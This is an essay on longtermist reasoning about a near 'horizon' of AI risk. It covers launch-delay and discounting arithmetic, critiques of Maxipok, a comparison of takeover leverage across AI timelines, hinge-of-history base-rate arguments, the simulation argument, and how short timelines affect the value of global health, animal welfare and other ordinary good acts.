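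Even a little concern for posterity greatly lengthens the delay people would accept. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, Bostrom's 8-month delay gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Another commenter calculated that people willing to give up a tenth of that for all later generations could wait 11 years and still have a life expectancy of 1,008 years. Others complained that Bostrom treats death as the worst outcome, when a few powerful people might use obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and that he never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence.

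In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk on their behalf. This objection is separate from the others, because a surgeon needs permission even for an operation that would lengthen the patient's life, and most of the people a failed launch would kill have never been asked.

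On a view that includes all future generations, ordinary deaths during the delay matter much less than the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of the launch against that background risk. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of success has fallen to the level of the yearly background risk. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and the background risk is the Stern Review's 0.1% a year, humanity should wait 29 years, when the launch risk will be just under 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, so even this view doesn't require near-certainty of success. On both views, making the launch safer is very valuable, and they differ mainly on how much is lost with each year of delay.

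### Survival may leave most of the value undecided

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this is sound only if nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible, an assumption they call Dichotomy. If Dichotomy is true, humanity secures almost all the value the future could hold by getting past the horizon safely.

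In their example against Maxipok, terrorists have weapons that carry a 1% risk of wiping out humanity this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also be somewhat authoritarian forever, making every later century 5% worse. Maxipok favours the government. But if surviving without it would give us a future worth 100, rejecting the government has an expected value of 99, while accepting it has an expected value of only 95.

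In general, an act changes the expected value of the future by

(change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (value if avoided) + (new chance of avoiding it) × (change in that value)

MacAskill and Assadi call the first part existential impact and the second trajectory impact. Maxipok leaves out the second part, and this omission is harmless only if nobody can do much to change that part.

One reason to believe Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation may eventually work out what is good and pursue it. A permanent dictator, however, might never work out what is good, or might do so and not care. The dictator could even avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Wealth might help, because people who have all they want for themselves could spend the rest on doing good. But they could also spend it on building temples to their god, or on competing to be the richest person alive.

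Another reason is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than typical uses. A future would then be nearly worthless unless people aimed at that best use. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, which suggests that some experiences are vastly better than others. But pleasant feelings seem to grow only with the logarithm of whatever causes them, and most people whom MacAskill and Assadi asked would refuse a 50% risk of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the best use is that much better. They add that Dichotomy wouldn't follow even if it were, because different groups may divide up space. If the groups that use their share in the best way control a tenth of space, the future gets about a tenth of its possible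 value. Raising that share to 11% would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

Such improvements matter in the long run only if they last. Lock-in would make them last, and MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century. They suggest working on any issue where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, including the rights of digital beings and the ownership of other star systems.

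The case against Dichotomy is strong, but it doesn't show that improving the future is as feasible as protecting it. A person who can name a dangerous virus and a way to stop it knows more about what to do than someone trying to improve the values of a galactic civilisation. The timing of lock-in also matters. If it comes with the arrival of advanced AI, what happens before the horizon determines both whether humanity survives and how good its future is. If it comes a century later, people living in a world already safe from extinction may have more influence over the future's value than we do.

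### Is success worth more at some dates than at others?

So far the horizon has been fixed, but the value of the future, if we survive, may depend on when AI arrives. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note Forethought published in January 2026, estimates the size of this effect using three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

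In the 2027 scenario, a leading American company very probably reaches automation first, and progress is very fast afterward. Governments have hardly adapted, and no binding international agreements cover such systems. By 2035 the world has had another decade to get used to AI, though China may have taken the lead. By 2045 the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

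The note distinguishes work that reduces the risk of AI takeover from work that improves the future if there is no takeover, for example by preventing coups that use AI. The value of the first kind depends on how good that future would be, and the value of the second depends on the chance that a takeover won't happen.

To estimate how good the future would be, the authors, Mia and Will, assume that only a near-best future is worth much and that humanity must clear four hurdles to get one. Each author gives a probability of clearing each hurdle, assuming no AI takeover and success at the earlier hurdles. The product of the four probabilities is a "multiplier" for the value of the future.

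| | Mia 2027 | Mia 2035 | Mia 2045 | Will 2027 | Will 2035 | Will 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not seize nearly all power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold some power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and cooperate with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
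| Multiplier | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both authors give 2035 the highest multiplier. If AI arrives in 2027, they worry most that sudden progress will let a tiny group take control. Mia puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% for 2027, 10% for 2035 and 7% for 2045. If AI comes late, they worry most that an authoritarian government will control more of the future. Mia gives China a 10% chance of a decisive lead for 2027, 30% for 2035 and 50% for 2045.

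On Mia's figures, avoiding a takeover in the 2035 scenario is worth 0.27/0.21, or 1.29 times as much as avoiding one in the 2027 scenario. Work aimed at 2027 therefore has more leverage only if it can reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more. On Will's figures it must reduce it by 54% more. For work aimed at 2045 to beat work aimed at 2035, the required advantage is 93% on Mia's figures and 58% on Will's. (Mia's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which would lower the 93% to about 75%.)

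The authors think that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet the threshold for 2027, for much the same reasons Greenblatt gives. Donors probably don't, because a young field can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in two years. By 2035 the field will have had time to grow, and money might also pay for large numbers of AI researchers. If the effective altruism community grows at its past rate of 10–25% a year, its resources will be about two to six times larger after eight more years.

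For work on improving the future, the note tentatively favours 2045, when the chance of avoiding takeover is higher. It is unclear whether such work would also be easier by then. People would understand the problems better, but those worried about AI safety have close ties to today's leading companies and might have little access to a government project, especially a Chinese one.

Mia and Will call some of these estimates "illegible guesses", and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have given 2027 the highest value. They initially expected later dates to be better, and changed their minds mainly because of China. They consider the main point to be the conceptual one that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what happens afterwards. Anyone choosing what to work on still needs to weight the ratios by the probability of each date, as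 Ord and Levin do.

The levels of the multipliers may matter more than their peak in 2035. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 80%, raising Will's multiplier for 2027 from 0.044 to 0.054 does as much good as cutting takeover risk by 18 percentage points. Raising Mia's by the same amount, from 0.21 to 0.22, does only as much good as cutting the risk by about 4 points. So two people who agree on the date and the risk can still disagree about whether to spend the remaining years preventing takeover or preventing coups.

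### Tiny probabilities and effects nobody can foresee

With 10⁵⁸ future people at stake, a 1 in 10⁵⁶ chance of preventing extinction is worth as much as $1 million spent on the very poor. Many people think a moral theory is flawed if it makes our choices depend on such small chances. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

Tarsney shows how a seemingly moderate case can depend on unlikely possibilities. Suppose an act adds p to the chance that humanity still exists in a thousand years. After that, unpredictable events may undo the difference at a rate of r per year, for example by causing extinction anyway. If civilisation stays on Earth and each year is worth v, the act is worth pv/r. If people spread through space at a steady speed, the value of each year eventually grows with the cube of time, and the act's worth becomes roughly proportional to p/r⁴. Making r ten times smaller then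 multiplies the act's worth by 10,000 instead of 10. So if someone is 99% sure of one value of r but gives 1% to a value ten times smaller, the 1% possibility contributes about a hundred times as much to the act's expected worth as the 99%.

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people willing to act on minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs, but that for everyone else it may depend on claims about the world that are plausible but far from obvious. Thorstad's results on growth are similar, in that growth in the future's value helps the case much more when later risk is low.

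Ignoring every probability below some threshold, as a way to avoid fanaticism, can lose large benefits. If a million people could each cut existential risk by one in 100 million, together they would cut it by a percentage point, and that whole benefit would be lost if each of them ignored their own contribution. This is a reason to act on a small probability when it is a share of a large effect, but not to act on a 1 in 10⁵⁶ chance that no number of helpers could make likely. When risk is high before a near horizon, people can each contribute a small share of a large reduction, and the first row of the opening table shows that they can justify this work by its benefits to people alive now.

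Unpredictability is a different problem because it casts doubt on p itself. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that no one reasoning about consequences would rely on forecasts beyond a few centuries at most. Small changes can have large effects in complex systems, and Tarsney finds few examples of anyone correctly foreseeing what their choices would do even centuries later. But extinction and lock-in last, so people facing a near horizon only need to know whether an act makes the next few years safer.

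It may be hard to know even whether an act lowers or raises the risk of extinction. A safety technique can help a company build dangerous systems sooner, and Bostrom warns that a pause called too early could make people less willing to accept one later. Suppose an act has a 51% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. In expectation, it saves 160 people alive today, instead of the 8,000 it would save if it were certain to lower the risk. If the act costs $1 million, it is still about twice as good as giving the money to the very poor. If the odds are 50.5% to 49.5%, the two are about equally good.

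## Is it too improbable that we live at such a moment?

If existential risk ends within a few years and humanity survives, people alive today will have had more influence over the future than almost anyone else who ever lives. MacAskill argued in 2020 that this would be an astonishing coincidence, and that we should doubt our reasoning rather than believe it. He has since changed his mind, but the argument still matters because it is a reason to doubt the idea of a decisive period, and it doesn't rely on forecasts about AI.

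### The base-rate argument

MacAskill begins by assuming that, before looking at specific evidence, you should reason as if you were a random member of the whole population (the Self-Sampling Assumption). Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot with no other evidence should put the chance of being one of its 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million.

The same reasoning applies to everyone still to come. If a billion people live in each century of the billion years that the Earth should stay habitable, there will be 10,000 trillion people. If humanity also settles 0.1% of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, with as many people around each, the total will be a trillion trillion. The prior probability that you and I are among the million most influential people ever is then one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of getting a royal flush three times in a row. If only a hundred trillion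 people are still to come, it is one in 100 million.

Improbable things happen all the time. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, and we still accept it when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls the hinge claim "fishy" in this sense, because bad reasoning could plausibly explain why we believe it. Present events are more vivid to us than future ones, and people who want more action against extinction have a motive to overrate the danger.

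Evidence can overcome a low prior only if it has a large Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A well-run medical trial that just reaches statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million, and MacAskill doubted that informal arguments about future technology could provide evidence that strong.

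Large Bayes factors aren't rare. Someone who reads the winning numbers off a lottery ticket gets one in a few seconds, because people seldom misread their tickets. So it matters how often people would think they lived at the hinge of history when they didn't. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, an earlier version of the argument from 2019, MacAskill suggested a 1% chance of such a false alarm, which limits the Bayes factor to 100. That would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000. His credence that this is the most influential century was between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called made-up and unstable.

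### What if humanity might not survive?

Mogensen objects that MacAskill's wording takes humanity's survival for granted, and shows that the prior changes a great deal without that assumption. Let N be the number of present and future people, in millions. If we knew N, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/N. When N is uncertain, we have to average 1/N over its possible values. Averaging N first and then dividing gives the wrong answer, because a small chance of a small N adds little to the average of N but a lot to the average of 1/N.

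Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, and otherwise a trillion trillion people will follow. Then

prior = 0.1 × 1/7,700 + 0.9 × 1/10¹⁸ ≈ 1/77,000

This figure is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's. Counting the roughly 100 billion people who have already lived would lower it again, but Mogensen thinks they are irrelevant to the choice between acting now and leaving resources to later people.

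But nearly all of that 1 in 77,000 comes from the possibility that we are the last generation. If humanity survives, the chance is still one in a million trillion. The argument about the horizon depends on the present being exceptional in that case too, because under that argument people who live after the danger will have far less existential risk to remove. Mogensen's correction makes it easier to believe that we live in a dangerous time, but it doesn't explain why we would be at the very start of an enormous future.

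### Being early

Shlegeris (2020) argues in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* that the real coincidence is our living so extraordinarily early, which anyone who believes in a vast future already accepts. If about a tenth of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, being in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people.

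On MacAskill's numbers, the chance of being among the million most influential people out of a trillion trillion is 1 in 10^18. The chance of being among the first 100 billion people is 1 in 10 trillion, which accounts for thirteen of those eighteen orders of magnitude. If the million most influential people are all in that early group, the remaining chance is 1 in 100,000. If they are all alive now, it is about 1 in 8,000 for a random living person, and much higher for someone who works in AI policy.

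This requires a reason to expect early people to be influential. Shlegeris gives the familiar reasons that everyone still lives on one planet and that dangerous technologies may arrive before the ones that make a civilisation safe.

MacAskill accepts much of this, and adds that today's economic growth can't last. If the economy grew at 2% a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to produce 10¹⁹ times as much as the whole economy does today. Periods of fast growth must therefore be rare, and people are most likely to invent something decisive during them. But he thought these considerations pointed to the next few thousand years rather than our own lifetimes. A shorter horizon needs more specific evidence, such as evidence about when AI will arrive.

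Toby Ord, in a comment on MacAskill's 2019 post, proposed a different prior. Extinction and lock-in can each happen only once, so the chance that such an event first occurs in a given century should fall over time. Ord used a version of Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened from how long it has failed to happen. Measured in lifetimes instead of years, the coming century is about a twentieth of human history so far, which gives a prior of 5%, or 2.5% on the variant Ord prefers.

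MacAskill objected that, under the same rule, the first person who ever lived should have been 50% confident of being the strongest person ever. The rule also gives different answers depending on whether we start counting from the first mammals or the industrial revolution. Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, since one strong person doesn't stop a stronger one from being born later. He also objected that MacAskill's prior assigns almost no probability to extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century before anyone has looked at the evidence.

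The choice of prior matters most here. The next table gives the resulting credence for two false-alarm rates, on the assumption that people living at a decisive time would certainly see strong-seeming evidence of it. The middle row scales Ord's 5% down to a five-year period.

| Prior | False alarms in 1 period out of 100 | False alarms in 1 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill, this century) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
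| 0.25% (Ord's rule, next five years) | 20% | 2.4% |
| 5% (Ord's rule, this century) | 84% | 34% |

Ord seems right that a one-off event needs a prior that falls with time, but the middle row still justifies some caution about a very near horizon. On the five-year figures used earlier, a 20% credence that the danger is about to end makes cutting risk now matter about 400 times as much as making the same proportional cut later, while a 2.4% credence makes it matter about 50 times as much. Ord's rule also concerns whether a decisive event will happen, not whether anyone can affect it.

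### Doomed, powerless or simulated

Someone who keeps the Self-Sampling Assumption and still believes that we are unusually important has to give up something else, which Mogensen (2019) suggests in *Doomsday rings twice* may be the hope that humanity will survive. Suppose that 100 billion people will ever live if humanity dies out soon and 100 trillion if it survives, and that the 10 billion who live through the time of perils are the most important in both cases. A random person has a 10% chance of being one of those 10 billion if humanity dies out soon, but only a 0.01% chance if it survives. Because the first chance is a thousand times higher, discovering that you are one of them should raise a 5% credence in early extinction to 98%.

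An older doomsday argument reaches the same conclusion from how early we were born. One way to block it is to give more prior credence to worlds that contain more people, which exactly cancels the shift toward doom. Mogensen argues that this can cancel only one such shift, and that it is already needed to cancel the one from our merely being at this place and time. Our importance would then remain as separate evidence of doom.

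The alternative is to conclude that we are less important than we seem. Complicated networks and sluggish institutions may prevent our efforts from having any effect on the risk. Mogensen leans towards this view but isn't sure of it. If it is correct, the third step of the argument, that people can change the odds, fails even if the danger is real and about to end.

It would be odd to settle whether we live at such a moment by counting people, because we can directly investigate whether a safety test catches a dangerous AI system or a treaty holds. Ord compares MacAskill's reasoning to a story of Bostrom's in which a philosopher tells physicists not to bother with a cheap experiment to decide between two theories. The philosopher is already almost certain that one is true because it implies a trillion times as many observers. Most people think the physicists should run the experiment anyway.

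Others conclude that we may be living in a computer simulation. Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can run detailed simulations of its past, advanced civilisations almost never run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. Harris reports in *The simulation argument reconsidered* that Bostrom puts the probability that we are simulated at about 20%, and the philosopher David Chalmers at about 25%.

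Our apparent importance could raise those figures. Historians study the industrial revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia, and our descendants might simulate the arrival of advanced AI far more often than a quiet century. If so, most people who seem to live at the hinge of history would be simulated. Shlegeris thinks the base-rate argument leads to this conclusion. If being an early human is too great a coincidence, then either the future is small, or we are simulated, or we are very confused. MacAskill preferred the more ordinary explanation that some of the arguments for our importance are weak.

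If we are simulated, preventing extinction probably achieves much less. The simulation may stop soon whatever we do, and its makers can start another. Suppose a project to reduce existential risk does 1,000 times as much good as an ordinary kindness if we are not simulated and no good if we are, while the kindness does the same good either way. At a 20% credence that we are simulated, the project does 800 times as much expected good as the kindness. At 99% it does ten times as much, and at 99.9% the two are equal. Credences like Bostrom's and Chalmers's therefore make little difference to what anyone should do.

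Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, adds that if many copies of us exist in many short simulations, someone who helps a neighbour does so in all of them. This raises the value of helping people and animals now, though Tomasik roughly calculates that work on the far future is still several orders of magnitude more valuable. He also quotes a reply to the whole line of thought: most people who think they are Napoleon are in mental institutions, but if you think you are Napoleon, you should still act like him, because your actions matter a great deal if you are right.

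### Has influence been growing?

MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that people's influence has grown over time, mainly because they know more, and will probably keep growing. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice came into being in piles of straw. They could do nothing about asteroids, had no idea how long humanity might last, and probably thought slavery was natural. We would rather they had left their money to us than tried to improve the distant future themselves.

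The comparison with 1970 is closer, but scientists hadn't yet developed the idea of nuclear winter, and philosophers had barely begun to study the ethics of future populations. People in later centuries will presumably find similar gaps in our knowledge, so MacAskill concluded that altruists should generally invest for the future rather than act now.

Mogensen notices a conflict between this and the base-rate argument. MacAskill says little about whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200. His case rests mostly on our being more influential than everyone before us, which the Self-Sampling Assumption makes improbable too. The claim that earlier people had less influence is also strange, since everything we do depends on what they did. MacAskill can make it only because he leaves out whatever good people do through "investment".

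Mogensen finds no clear meaning for "investment". MacAskill counts saving money and spending time on recruiting more altruists as investment, but seems to treat founding a religion that shapes values for centuries as direct work. It is unclear whether spending money on recruitment or helping existing altruists become more powerful would count as investment. The natural definition, using resources now for the sake of a distant result, fails because it would make all work to protect the far future investment, leaving no choice between investment and direct work.

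The measure also doesn't compare spending now with investing, which is the comparison an altruist needs. Suppose that in every century a coin spent and a coin invested did equal amounts of good, and that both amounts kept rising. Influence as MacAskill defines it would rise steadily, but nobody would ever have a reason to prefer saving. Shlegeris makes a related point about the base-rate argument. If early people can invest and let their money grow for thousands of years, they have far better opportunities to do good than most people who will ever live. Anyone who thinks such importance is too improbable should also doubt the benefits of investing.

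A near horizon weakens the inductive argument in a simpler way. Knowledge may keep growing for centuries, but if existential risk ends in 2031, better-informed people in 2100 will have hardly any risk left to reduce. Influence over that risk could rise until just before the horizon and then collapse. Shlegeris expected something like this, and suspected that the year someone builds the first superintelligence would matter more than 2020. The trend is therefore a reason to act in 2029 rather than 2027, if people will understand the danger better by then and can still do something about it.

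### Alarms that people survived

People have often thought they lived at a decisive moment. In the third century BCE, the statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to crush the rival Chinese states at once, calling it "the one moment in ten thousand ages". John Adams, later the second US president, wrote that America's new institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and that if they began wrongly, they would return to the right path only by accident. In 1960, the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow warned American scientists that unless countries agreed to limit nuclear weapons, some would certainly go off within ten years.

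MacAskill uses Li Si as an example of people overrating their own time, but Li Si was partly right. Qin united China, and although the dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later, emperors ruled there, with interruptions, for another two thousand years. Unification was a great turning point, but it left plenty for later people to decide. Adams may also have been right about his own influence, and MacAskill allows that the American founders could be an exception to his rule that people in the past didn't know when they were influential. Snow's warning is harder to judge. No country used a nuclear weapon in war during the 1960s, but in 1963 the main nuclear powers agreed to stop most kinds of nuclear test, and warnings like Snow's may have helped bring about that agreement.

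Past alarms about extinction are also hard to learn from, because if one had been correct, nobody would be here to record it. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each face three real dangers, with a 50% chance of dying out each time. About 125 survive all three, and their historians will find that every past alarm came to nothing. They would be wrong to infer from this that the next danger is harmless.

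The record is still some evidence. If another 1,000 civilisations faced three false alarms, all of them would survive. Someone who knows only that their civilisation has survived three alarms should then think it eight times as likely that the alarms were false as that they were real. But if each real danger had a 20% chance of causing extinction, 512 of the first group would survive, and the ratio would be only about two to one. A short record of survival is therefore strong evidence against near-certain extinction, but weak evidence against the levels of risk that most worried people believe in. Predictions of lesser disasters, such as Snow's, are more informative because people would have been around to see them come true.

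Past alarms are also weak evidence about a danger that works in a new way. MacAskill listed nuclear power, trains, bicycles and horse manure among the things people had feared too much, but admitted that these were anecdotes and that he would like to see a proper study. By 2025, he had drawn a different lesson from people's record of prediction. He told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that he had been informally comparing forecasts that assume broad historical trends will continue with forecasts based on what is driving events. He said the second kind had done better on the early spread of COVID-19, the date of the vaccine, solar power and progress in AI.

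MacAskill admitted that he should have tested this more formally, and that expert forecasters did not share many of his new views. He also argued that AI progress should be faster in the next five to ten years than in other decades, because spending on AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. This is the kind of evidence needed to answer the base-rate argument, because it gives a reason to single out these particular years. But it concerns progress in AI, and someone could accept it and still doubt that existential risk will end when the rapid progress does.

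## Do ordinary good acts matter less near the horizon, or after it?

Most good acts, such as paying for a vaccine, sitting with a sick neighbour or keeping a promise, have nothing to do with existential risk. A near horizon could reduce the good these acts do, or it could leave that good unchanged and make other acts more important by comparison. Whether it reduces the good depends partly on whether the risk ends in extinction or safety.

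### A child saved this year

Suppose a vaccine saves a child who would then live 60 more years. If there is a 20% chance that humanity dies out in year five, the child can expect

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 5 = 49 years

If extinction in year five were certain, the child would have only 5. But AI might also lead to medicine that stops ageing. If there is a 10% chance that the child lives a thousand years, and still a 20% chance of extinction, the sum becomes

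0.7 × 60 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 143 years

| Chance of extinction in year five | Chance of a thousand-year life | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60 |
| 20% | 0% | 49 |
| 20% | 1% | 58 |
| 20% | 10% | 143 |
| 50% | 10% | 127 |
| 100% | 0% | 5 |

If distant years count in full, a chance of about 1.2% of a thousand-year life is enough to make up for everything the child loses to a 20% risk of extinction. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the ordinary 60-year life is worth about 28 years, the risk of extinction lowers that to about 23, and the 10% chance of a thousand-year life raises it only to about 24.

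Even in the bottom row of the table, the rescue is not pointless. People readily pull an 85-year-old out of a river, though that person may have only about five years left. Acts with quick benefits lose less of their value than the rescue does. Relieving a month of severe pain this year does the same good even if everyone dies five years from now.

### Help that pays off late

A scholarship or a new hospital may do most of its good after year five. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025) considers what this means for a biologist who gives to charity. If superintelligence comes soon and goes horribly, the biologist won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help that badly.

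Treating children for parasitic worms is a good example, because much of the expected benefit is higher earnings as adults. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that raising the yearly discount rate from 4% to 7% to account for AI and other upheavals would make deworming charities look about 45% less cost-effective.

A single discount rate is too crude here because it shrinks all late benefits alike. Under the odds that gave the child 143 years, extra earnings from year ten onwards are lost if humanity dies out and are worth almost nothing if everyone becomes rich. Deworming therefore keeps about 70% of its value, while the vaccine is worth about 2.4 times as much as before. Two programmes that seemed equally good before accounting for AI would now differ in value by a factor of more than three.

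In July 2026, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 funding for programmes recommended by GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it did so mainly because it expects more money for such work in future. A secondary reason was that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for such giving. One of the grants pays for antibiotics for infants in Burkina Faso, a treatment that reduced child deaths by roughly 14% in a large trial.

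Some slow work could become more valuable, though. Coefficient Giving has also asked for proposals on how to prepare global health for transformative AI, and Mousa (2026), in *Coefficient Giving RFP*, describes a future in which AI delivers cures in a few years that would otherwise have taken decades. Regulators and health services would then be the bottleneck, and countries would need clinical trial sites, which take a long time to set up. AI might also make some poor countries worse off by automating the remote work they sell to richer ones. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development?* argues that the effect of AI on a poor country depends on what is holding that country back.

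Other researchers at Rethink Priorities address a stronger claim in *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (2025). Its defenders argue that AI will solve the other problems, that it will kill everyone first, or that it will change the world so much that we should wait and plan again afterwards. The researchers reply that five years of gains are worth having even if AI then takes over the work. They add that a lack of intelligence may not be the main obstacle. Excellent HIV drugs already exist, for example, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the support for delivering them. AI may also make faster progress against malaria than against factory farming, because meat companies will have AI too, while no industry will use it to oppose malaria control.

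They point out that if there is a 90% chance of avoiding extinction, work on health will still have been worthwhile in those 90% of cases. This fits the arithmetic for the child, who loses 11 years out of 60 at a 20% risk. They argue against waiting because organisations that stop work lose their expertise, and because uncertainty about the world after AI is just as much of a problem for work on AI. They also recall that Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that, barring something quite unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government, none of which happened.

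One commenter objected that these replies miss the usual reason for preferring work on AI, which is that AI matters more, even if other work is still useful. The researchers had deliberately left out that comparison. Another commenter suggested a milder claim, that AI removes 50–90% of the value of other work. That may be about right for some projects whose benefits come late, but it is much too pessimistic about saving a child's life unless extinction is very likely.

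### Pledges to farm animals

Campaigners for farm animals often win pledges that take decades to do most of their good, such as a company's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Vaintrob and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, doubt that McDonald's would keep such a promise once AI had transformed the economy. McDonald's or egg farms might not exist by then. They advise campaigners to count only the suffering a pledge prevents before the transformation, unless there is a specific reason to think its effects will last.

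Allowing for AI can greatly reduce the estimated value of a pledge. One estimate for the group Anima International in Poland assumed that pledges stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West think a different schedule accounts better for AI, though they don't strongly endorse it. That schedule lowers the median to 9 years, so each pledge does about a quarter as much good if the benefit falls roughly in proportion. Vaintrob and West also suggest a simpler discount of 10% a year, which gives a pledge that takes effect in five years a 59% chance of still mattering by then.

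One objection is that much more may be at stake after the transformation. If there is a 1% chance that factory farming continues throughout a 50,000-year future, we should expect 500 years of it on average. An act that lowered that chance from 1% to 0.9% would prevent 50 years of factory farming in expectation, ten times as much as a complete ban for the next five years. Vaintrob and West reject such bets unless someone can explain why the act would have the intended effect in such a different world, because it could just as easily do harm.

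People also disagree about whether factory farming could survive at all. In a comment on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, one reader observed that effective altruists outside animal welfare tend to be almost certain that transformative AI will end it, while most of those inside the field are not. Lewis Bollard, who funds farm animal work, is pessimistic about the next few years and somewhat more hopeful about the longer run in Open Philanthropy's *What could AI mean for animals?*

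This disagreement affects what campaigners should do now. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, recommends grants that would still be useful if AGI arrived soon. For example, if AI is about to make meat grown from cells much easier to produce, persuading regulators to allow it becomes more valuable. *The future will be weirder than that* (2026) criticises such reasoning for assuming that AI will transform laboratories but leave regulators as they are. On that view, either AI progress slows and ordinary campaigning remains worthwhile, or superintelligence changes politics as thoroughly as science.

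How much ordinary good acts matter depends largely on how long laws keep working normally after AI can make major inventions. If AI can design cheap meat in 2028 and laws still work normally until 2038, a campaign to legalise the meat could spare tens of billions of animals a year. If laws work normally for only six months after AI can design it, the campaign will probably achieve nothing.

### Would a coming end take away the point?

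The arithmetic for the child assumes that five years of life are worth as much with extinction ahead as without it. In *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives reasons to doubt this. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after we die.

Scheffler asks the reader to imagine living a normal lifespan but knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. In a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile, so humanity will die out even though nobody dies early. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do, see less reason to do it and stop caring about it.

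Cancer research would suffer because a cure may be far off, and much of its value lies in helping many people for a long time. Scheffler thinks that art and scholarship might suffer too, and perhaps even the enjoyment of books and food, because we think of a good life as having a place in a continuing human history. If he is right, we depend on future people more than we realise. Everyone now alive will die, and few people think this makes their work pointless, but they might find it pointless if they learned that nobody would come after them.

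People could lose enthusiasm for their activities without those activities losing value, so Scheffler imagines a drug that would make people falsely believe that humanity will continue. He thinks we wouldn't expect the drug to restore the value of our activities, which suggests we believe their value depends on later people actually existing. He allows that this belief could be mistaken. He finds the belief convincing for cancer research but is less sure about intellectual work.

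Scheffler also makes exceptions for relief from extreme pain, which would matter as much as ever, and for friendship, which would keep much of its importance. The most basic kindness would therefore still matter if extinction were near. Reforming a court system is the kind of long project that he thinks would lose its appeal, but freeing an innocent prisoner five years before the end still gives that person five years of freedom. Promises vary in the same way. A promise to visit a friend on Sunday doesn't depend on future generations, while a promise to a dying scholar to finish a dictionary is largely for the sake of people who will use it later.

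In his commentary in the book, Harry Frankfurt thinks Scheffler underestimates how much would still matter. People value many things for their own sake, and these need no future audience. A painter can care about getting a picture right even if nobody will ever see it. On this view, kindness and fairness would still matter to the extent that people value them for themselves and not only for what they lead to. In *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, Gray (2017) likewise argues that value and meaning could survive both of Scheffler's cases.

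Susan Wolf's reply, "The Significance of Doomsday", discusses an example from Scheffler's lectures. In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe will eventually break apart. We laugh because that is billions of years away. Scheffler admits that he can't quite say why a distant end should leave us untroubled when a near one would not, and suggests that we can't grasp such long periods. Wolf suggests that if eventual extinction doesn't make our lives pointless, people who despaired at imminent extinction may be making a mistake. Once over the shock, they might find good reason to look after one another.

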